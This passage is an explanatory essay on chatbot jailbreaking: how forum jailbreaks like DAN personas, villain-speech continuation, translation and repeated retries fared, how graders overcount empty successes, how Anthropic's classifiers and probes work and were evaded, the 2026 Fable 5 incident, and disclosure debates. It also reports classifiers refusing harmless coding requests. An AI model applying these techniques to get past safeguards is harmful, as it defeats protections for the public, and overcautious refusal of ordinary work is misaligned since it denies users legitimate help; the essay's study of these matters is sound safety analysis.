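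The 2.8% figure for Discord averages over all 71 alterations, so it isn't the chance that a Discord user had with the original prompt either. An alteration can ruin a prompt as well as improve it. Prompts with an added emotional appeal worked 4.9% of the time, compared with 1.2% for prompts in a simple letter-substitution code.

The paper's numbers aren't entirely consistent either. It reports 199,368 tests and attributes the extra ones to retries after technical errors. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and there were 312 prompts before the researchers removed duplicates, so they may have tested the duplicates as well. A later table gives success rates of 11% and 17% without explaining why they are so much higher. The table covers 22,152 tests, one-ninth of the total, so it might count a prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine models.

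The study is reasonable evidence that most forum prompts, in most of the forms tested, did not get clearly harmful answers from the commercial models of early 2025. It can't show how much the recipes added, because that would require testing the same requests without them.

### Fifty tries and a thousand people

A success rate of 2% can still produce plenty of successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

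1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts, the chance that it works at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Someone who tries it that many times in an evening will therefore probably see it work.

The same thing happens across a community. If 1,000 people each try a jailbreak once and it fails 98% of the time, about 20 will succeed. If only those 20 post screenshots, a visitor to the forum sees 20 successes and no failures, even though nobody has lied.

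Independence is a strong assumption, though. An average of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance of working, or that one request in 50 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a request is no better than sending it once, and a user would do better to try different ones. Real models are probably somewhere in between.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested how often retrying works without a recipe. They sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model in their original wording. None succeeded on a single attempt, but when they sent each request 100 times, a grading model found at least one useful harmful answer for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the replies and put the figure at about 42%, by an informal standard. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may be more consistent. But a hobbyist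 who tried 100 different recipes on this model might have had similar results and concluded that a few of the recipes worked.

Yu and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite 766 failed prompts from their experiment, for up to 100 rounds each, and 729 eventually worked. A 3% chance of success per round would be enough to produce that result, so it doesn't show that the rewriting was powerful. The rewriting may well have helped, since the 37 prompts that never worked were all very short and simple. To measure how much, the researchers would have needed to resend the original prompts just as many times.

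One jailbreak can look better than another only because it was given more attempts. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, repeated rewording succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 attempts per request, while a nested science-fiction story succeeded on 32% with one attempt. When both had up to five attempts, the story succeeded on 66% and rewording on 16%.

### Replies that only look like successes

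Jailbreak results also depend on what counts as an answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The earlier paper had shown the beginning of what looked like instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues read GPT-4's full replies, they found nothing anyone could use, and most of the output was vague or incoherent.

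They called such cases empty jailbreaks, and built a grading method to catch them. A grading model first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero. A reply rated 2 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing scores 0.375, the average of its rescaled ratings of 0.25 and 0.5. A reply in which a persona boasts about having no rules but says nothing useful also scores close to zero.

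Many researchers searched replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted everything else as a success. Souly and colleagues compared this method with human judgments of 1,361 replies and found that it scored the replies too high by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. For translated requests, Nguyen and colleagues got a success rate of 96.0% with the phrase search but 2.7% with a grader using the StrongREJECT criteria. In 31 of the 50 replies they checked from one model, the model had just translated the request back into English.

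In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label 330 replies in which GPT-4o mini hadn't refused a jailbreak. Only 73, or 22%, gave a complete and relevant answer to the original question. Their standard was strict, because a partial answer counted as a failure even if it contained something harmful.

A phrase search makes jailbreaks look too strong. Better graders still disagree, and a strict one can make jailbreaks look too weak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of these graders on the same 330 replies. The StrongREJECT method agreed with the human labels 93.0% of the time in Mu's test, but only 80.9% of the time in Huang and colleagues' test, which used a different grading model. With that model, it missed about three-quarters of the real successes.

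Unlike a phrase search, hobbyists read the replies, so they would have noticed a model repeating their question back in English. But most of them couldn't have told whether a long, confident answer about chemistry or malware was correct, and checking would sometimes have been dangerous or illegal.

### Is a jailbroken model smarter?

One popular belief was that safety training makes a chatbot stupider and that a jailbreak restores its full intelligence. This is hard to test with forbidden questions, because checking whether a bomb recipe works is dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway.

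They measured the loss of accuracy relative to the same model before it learned to refuse:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the relative drop in a model's accuracy after jailbreaking. If a model originally gets 90% of the questions right and a jailbroken version gets 45% right, the tax is 50%. If jailbreaking made the model more accurate, the tax would be negative. The calculation leaves out questions that the model still refuses, so a jailbreak that rarely works can have a low tax.

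Jailbreaks often made a model's answers much less accurate. One method, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced accuracy on primary-school maths by up to 92% of its original level. Other methods lowered accuracy almost not at all, including one that fills the context with examples of the model answering similar questions. There was no clear relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answers were.

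The jailbreaks that reduced accuracy least are the most informative about the belief, because they restored nearly all of the models' original accuracy. That would have been impossible if learning to refuse had damaged the models' abilities. If the training had only suppressed those abilities, the models should also have done worse on subjects they had not been trained to refuse, but one model trained to refuse maths scored 84.6% on questions about the humanities and social sciences, compared with 83.6% before the training.

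These models had learned an artificial refusal, which might differ from ordinary safety training, so the researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with its usual training. They rewrote maths problems to be about things like bombs, so that Claude would refuse them, and made a matching set about things like unicorns to check that the strange wording wasn't what lowered accuracy. Jailbreaks got Claude to answer the bomb problems, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the unicorn problems.

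More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's models, using multiple-choice questions that were mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the text, and the larger models were better at reading it. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between small and large Llama models, but Zhu and colleagues used newer models and mostly different jailbreaks.

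The 7.7% may slightly underestimate how much accuracy a typical user would lose, because the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question for each jailbreak and kept the best result. They also found jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.69.

The evidence is against the belief that a jailbreak makes a model smarter. At best, the model stays about as capable as it was. It can easily seem smarter to someone whose question it used to refuse, because they have no answer from before the jailbreak to compare with the new one.

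### How useless parts survive

Prompt-sharing could preserve a useless ingredient indefinitely. People copied whole prompts, so a sentence that did nothing spread along with the sentences that worked.

Voting doesn't necessarily remove sentences that have no effect. Imagine 100 versions of a jailbreak that differ only in a meaningless detail and each work 20% of the time. Five people try each version. By chance, about six of the versions will work for at least three of the five people. Those six will get good reviews and rise in the rankings, and other users will copy them, including the meaningless details that seem to set them apart.

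Editing has a similar bias. Suppose a prompt works half the time. If someone adds a useless sentence and the next attempt succeeds, they will probably keep it. If someone else deletes the sentence and tries once, the attempt will fail half the time, and they will then probably put it back. The prompt gets longer without getting better, which would explain why Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks kept growing although length had no significant relation to success.

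Yu and colleagues found that longer prompts worked more often, but the correlation was about 0.21, so length would account for only around 4% of the variation. Seven of their participants believed that more complicated prompts would work better, and asked ChatGPT to complicate theirs.

Yu and colleagues tested which parts mattered in the most effective of the 448 prompts, which asked the model to play an amoral AI that never refuses. Changing the AI's name made little difference, which fits the researchers' observation that many variants of DAN differed only in the name and worked about equally well. Removing every mention of the character's lack of morals cut the success rate by almost half, and so did removing the orders never to refuse. Removing the demand for detail made the answers less detailed but didn't make the model refuse much more often.

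This result contradicts the strongest form of the trial-and-error view, because some ingredients clearly mattered and a theory could have picked them out. The character view predicts that the character's morals matter more than its name. But the orders never to refuse also mattered, which fits the idea of competing objectives at least as well. The researchers tested only one prompt, and only on requests for misinformation. They had chosen it for its high score, so it might have scored somewhat lower on any retest, but the version with a new name shows that this effect was small.

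Most jailbreaking outside the forums may not have involved elaborate recipes. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) drew on more than two million chatbot conversations, including some from hacking events where people tried to break models. It measured the complexity of a sample of about 104,000 conversations in 12 ways, such as variety of vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses.

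Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, the average difference was 0.016. The largest difference between successful jailbreaks and ordinary conversations was in length, at 0.20. Ignoring ties, a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary message about 60% of the time.

The study counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a program rated both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies as toxic. Someone who swore at a chatbot and got a rude reply could count, while someone who politely obtained instructions for a burglary might not. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks get, because their method would miss many complex jailbreaks if the wording was polite. Users also have no reason to write something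 complicated when a simple request works.

### Old recipes in 2026

Jailbreak recipes do seem to become less effective over time. Huang and colleagues tried 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with newer models. Small models were sometimes harder to jailbreak than large ones, but often because they couldn't follow the jailbreak's instructions. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the older methods it compared either failed or triggered filters before reaching the model.

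Anthropic's newer models also have separate classifiers, and most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested almost never evaded them. A few did get through, and the most effective, an automated attack, did so at least 92% of the time. These studies mainly tested methods from researchers and professional red teamers, so they don't show how often a prompt copied from a forum would work on the newest models.

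### What the communities could have found out

Crowds are good at finding rare weaknesses. If 1,000 people each try a jailbreak that works 2% of the time, about 20 will succeed, so 20 screenshots are poor evidence that a jailbreak is reliable, but a crowd that size will probably find one that works occasionally. A single genuine screenshot shows that a model can produce a certain reply, and a company that had promised the model couldn't would need to take that seriously.

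Communities could also detect large changes, such as the one that followed the GPT-3.5 update of November 2023. A prompt that still worked 68.5% of the time, as it had before the update, would have only about a 0.3% chance of failing five times in a row. So users who complained that a favourite prompt had suddenly stopped working could be right without keeping careful records.

Small improvements are much harder to detect. By the usual statistical standards, a tester needs about 290 attempts with each prompt to distinguish one that works 20% of the time from one that works 30%. Few hobbyists would have done that alone, and most of those Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no organised records. But 30 people could have collected enough data together by sending each version ten times and posting every result, including the refusals.

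## What AI companies learned from jailbreakers, and what they missed

AI companies were better placed than the forums to find out which jailbreaks worked. OpenAI could see both the prompts that failed in ChatGPT and the ones that worked, and it could test any of them a thousand times. But its own staff couldn't think of everything that millions of users would try. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) quotes a tweet by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman: "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." Brockman had just shared one of Alex Albert's posts about jailbreaks, and he said OpenAI was considering paying people to find weaknesses.

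A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them. The company also warned, suspended or banned users who kept sending prompts that broke its rules, so people could lose their accounts for the same jailbreaks that OpenAI might treat as free research.

### Did companies patch what people posted?

Many hobbyists believed that OpenAI watched the forums and patched what it found there. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, a podcast interview from April 2023, Albert, who ran Jailbreak Chat, said he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI looked at his site and used ideas from it in further training. He didn't say how he knew. He and the host, Nathan Labenz, thought OpenAI had been updating ChatGPT about every two weeks, with each update fixing some jailbreaks and missing others.

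The GPT-3.5 update of November 2023, which seems to have targeted shared jailbreaks, is better evidence, but OpenAI could have found them in its own records of conversations, where a popular jailbreak would appear repeatedly. Posting a prompt could therefore get it patched sooner even if nobody at OpenAI read Reddit, because more people would use it.

The Discord users who asked others not to repost their prompts may have been right to worry about publicity. Testing whether companies read the forums would require comparing how long public and private prompts lasted when they were equally effective and equally used.

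A patch could also block one wording without fixing the underlying weakness. According to Albert, the first jailbreaks of December 2022 just told ChatGPT to be an immoral character, and OpenAI soon fixed that. In April 2023 he got harmful answers from GPT-4 by having it continue a villain's speech. He called this a slight variation on the same theme and was surprised that it still worked.

### Hiring, contests and bounties

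Albert soon joined Anthropic as a "resident prompt engineer", as he told his newsletter's readers in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer*. According to the conference site AI Engineer, he joined in June 2023 and now leads Claude Relations, which helps developers build products with Anthropic's models. Neither job is mainly about security, so Anthropic may have wanted his skill with prompts more than his jailbreaks. Two months before he joined, he had said on the podcast that jailbroken Claude gave more specific harmful answers than jailbroken GPT-4, and Labenz had offered to put him in touch with people at Anthropic.

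OpenAI announced its first public bounty on the day of that interview. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reports rewards of $200 to $20,000 for security flaws, but jailbreaks didn't qualify. TechTarget quotes OpenAI's explanation that safety problems in a model are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The company asked people to report those problems through a separate form.

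The explanation is partly right. Refusals come from training, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. But a company can pay for a useful report even if the fix takes months. Albert said he didn't want money, but he wondered whether OpenAI's talk of safety was "lip service".

OpenAI later paid for some of this work. When it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said they did about as well as its o4-mini on jailbreak resistance tests, including StrongREJECT, and it opened a $500,000 red teaming contest. On 6 August, Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of the new models on X. Pliny had published the findings instead of submitting them privately (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, but it occasionally runs private campaigns that researchers can apply to join, on subjects such as biological risks.

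*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, so the pair know the system well and have an interest in changing it.

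Companies have also started to automate the search for weaknesses. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) points to reporting on a model that OpenAI built to find flaws in other models and help strengthen their defences.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

OpenAI's classifier did little against shared jailbreaks in 2023. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a stronger system that Anthropic developed. The company wrote a "constitution" that sets out which content is harmful and which is acceptable, then used it to generate many training examples. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

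According to UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking this system and found one fully successful jailbreak. But the system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its constitutional classifiers. The first version judged replies without seeing the requests, so it could miss harm that was only clear from reading both. The new version has an exchange classifier that reads the request and reply together. This takes more computing power, so the researchers added a detector that needs less. It checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

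In the final version, the cheap detector is a probe that reads the model's own activations. It scores each token, then smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one alarming word won't trigger it. When the smoothed score is high enough, the expensive classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65, so the classifier's lower score only partly offsets the probe's. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier and needs almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations.

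Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on most harmful requests in a subject. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an undefended model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
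|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The researchers rebuilt the first design for this comparison, which is why its refusal rate is lower than the 0.38% reported in 2025.

The savings are large, but the evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it looks. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No jailbreak got the final system to answer all eight questions in enough detail, but experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe.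 UK AISI has also reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers.

Anthropic's testers also checked how much harmful detail an answer contained, which most hobbyists couldn't do. Albert had tried something similar in 2023. He ran the jailbreaks on his site against about 50 questions and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each reply was offensive. This "jailbreak score" measured how many kinds of request a prompt worked on, which votes couldn't show. But it counted any offensive reply, however empty, although Albert had noticed that jailbroken GPT-4 tended to give bad answers without much detail.

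### Keeping a detector up to date

A classifier learns from past attacks and may miss new ones. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used the communities' own prompts to measure how quickly this happens. They combined archived copies of Jailbreak Chat with Shen and colleagues' collection, which they relabelled because they found the labels inaccurate, and added harmless requests from real chatbot users. The resulting dataset had 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. For each day, they sampled the Jailbreak Chat prompts in proportion to their votes, to approximate how widely people were using them.

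A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own past judgments, with no new human labels. When they allowed one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. It worked as well as retraining with human labels. This kind of training can reinforce mistakes, but here the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones because they resembled old ones. That fits the history of DAN, which users kept rewriting, and Albert's remark about variations on a theme.

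The method fails when an attack is completely new. For these attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that separates the jailbreak's wording from the harmful question, tries the wording on other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers. It missed more jailbreaks overall than the first (4.1%, with one false alarm per 100 harmless requests), but caught more of the unfamiliar, machine-generated attacks. It relies on jailbreaks being reusable, so a prompt that worked for only one question could escape it.

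These results probably overstate how well the detectors work, because the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about them and wouldn't adapt. The study also covers only single messages. Still, it makes the idea of a quick patch more plausible. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training may be months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a company can update a small classifier much more often. When a jailbreak stopped working overnight, the company may have updated a classifier and left the model unchanged.

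### Who had the ideas first?

Hobbyists stated some important ideas before researchers published tests of them. The dates below are the latest that each idea could have first appeared, since someone may have posted it earlier in a forum that nobody saved.

| Belief | Hobbyists | Published test | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new character can get past a refusal | December 2022 (first DAN prompts) | 2023 (Shen and colleagues) | By April 2023 (OpenAI's fix, according to Albert) |
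| A model that has begun an answer will continue it | April 2023 (Albert) | 2023 (*Jailbroken*) | 2024 (Qi and colleagues) |
| Safety training is weaker in less common languages | April 2023 (Albert) | 2023 (*Jailbroken*, for unusual formats in general) | 2026 (exchange classifier, for disguised text in general) |

The second row is the most striking. Albert said on the podcast that a model "just builds off" what it has already said. Labenz then suggested training models on replies in which the model starts badly and interrupts itself, though he expected this to have side effects. Qi and colleagues published essentially that defence 14 months later. There is no sign that they got the idea from the podcast. Labenz had also tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, so he wasn't an ordinary hobbyist.

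Jailbreakers also took ideas from researchers. One of Albert's best-known jailbreaks hid a request by splitting it into pieces, and he said he got the idea from a research paper he had seen on Twitter and from a jailbreak of Bing by a master's student.

Companies were also attacking their own models before ChatGPT existed. In August 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, along with nearly 39,000 attacks by paid crowd workers. Labenz recalled that the early GPT-4 he tested would attempt whatever he asked, including malicious code. Publication dates therefore can't prove that a company learned of a weakness from hobbyists, though they do show that hobbyists worked out some of the ideas using only the chat window, without access to companies' unpublished research.

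### Did companies know and accept the risk?

Perhaps the companies knew about these weaknesses and left some of them open because closing them would have made chatbots refuse too much. Users disliked refusals, and Albert mentioned on the podcast that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he didn't want a model to scold him. Small error rates also add up. Cunningham and colleagues say the first classifiers were harder to deploy because they required extra computing and refused 0.38% of traffic, or 3,800 requests per million. At the newer rate of 0.05%, there would be 500 refusals per million.

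This explains why companies were slow to add strict classifiers, but not why several leading models still had shallow refusals in 2025. Qi and colleagues' deeper safety training reduced usefulness only slightly, though companies may have found that it worked less well, or reduced usefulness more, on models larger than the small one in that experiment. Labenz had the impression that OpenAI added refusal examples to the training mix without being able to predict the result very well. If so, some of the weaknesses would have been accidents.

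Most companies wouldn't accept reports, and the fear of making chatbots refuse too much can't explain why, because accepting a report doesn't make a chatbot refuse anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company might ignore reports because a record of known dangers could help people sue it, but they don't show that this happened in any particular case.

They also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. The companies that made those models had either missed part of what the communities had published or decided not to act on it.

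### Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking.

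Pliny soon claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots on X, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safeguards. Hellard reports in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* that the government's order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had apparently shared their findings with Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly discussed the matter with US officials. Pliny's claim doesn't seem to have prompted the order.

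On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that the method got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

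If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers very little they didn't already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing this, but it named the models it tested, so others with access to the Amazon report could check. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Security expert Schneier (2026) was less forgiving, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The disagreement is partly about what the safeguards were for. A user got past a block, but Anthropic says the block covered many harmless tasks as a precaution, and that no one had reached the dangerous abilities it was meant to restrict.

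The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and The Decoder notes that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. More than three years earlier, one of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed had predicted that developers would struggle with ambiguous requests. A request to find and fix flaws in code is ambiguous because defenders make it every day and attackers can use the answer.

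### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's defence depended on the difference between a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, and a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. It said on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 after thousands of hours of testing, but that someone probably would eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and to catch successful attacks quickly. For this it kept customers' data for 30 days, which it admitted hurt its relationships with them.

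Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the practical problem is deciding which ones matter most. This is very different from the hobbyist idea that a patch fixes the problem for good.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, who had not yet agreed on a final version. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives an attacker no new ability is rated 0, regardless of the other scores.

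Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw would have rated highly then but would rate 0 today, because every security scanner can now detect the flaw. By this standard, the Amazon jailbreak would also rate at or near 0 if Anthropic's tests were right. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of the dispute, though Amazon is also helping to write the scale.

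A common scale could still be useful, because each company now grades reports by its own rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft but want published standards and a way to appeal to independent experts, since a company that advertises its model's resistance to attacks has a reason to play down the ones that succeed.

### Should people publish jailbreaks?

Albert defended open sharing on the podcast by saying that "sunlight's the best disinfectant". He didn't want a few hundred researchers inside AI companies to be the only people discussing how their models could fail. He also thought jailbreaks did little material harm in 2023, because a determined person could find most of the information online. He published prompts but held back the worst replies.

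The case for sharing jailbreaks was strong then. The models added little to what a search could find, many jailbroken answers were empty or wrong, and companies got a large supply of test prompts for free. Piet and colleagues' detector depended on jailbreaks that people had posted with dates and votes. Public examples also let outsiders check a company's safety claims.

Albert accepted that the balance could change, saying a future GPT-5 might be "a whole different ballgame". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that it has changed. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If a model can help with such things, these people can use a working prompt posted on X until the company blocks it. On Anthropic's draft scale, a published jailbreak gets the top score for how easy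 it is to find.

Keeping everything private also has drawbacks. The bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need its consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Someone who finds a method that works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the other companies. Some skilled people refuse to sign, and have nowhere else to report these jailbreaks safely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers choose to publish on X instead.

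Under a long-standing compromise in computer security, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, waits a few months for a fix and then publishes. Anthropic now runs a similar programme for Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak related to hacking without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they and Anthropic have settled on the timing. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons.

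The compromise works better for narrow flaws with quick fixes than for weaknesses that come from how a model learned to refuse. If a fix takes a year, the finder must either stay silent that long or publish a jailbreak that still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that people who find jailbreaks should be free to describe them in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, without releasing the full prompts. They also want an independent body to receive reports and pass them to every affected company. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. AI companies still decide whether to respond to the reports.
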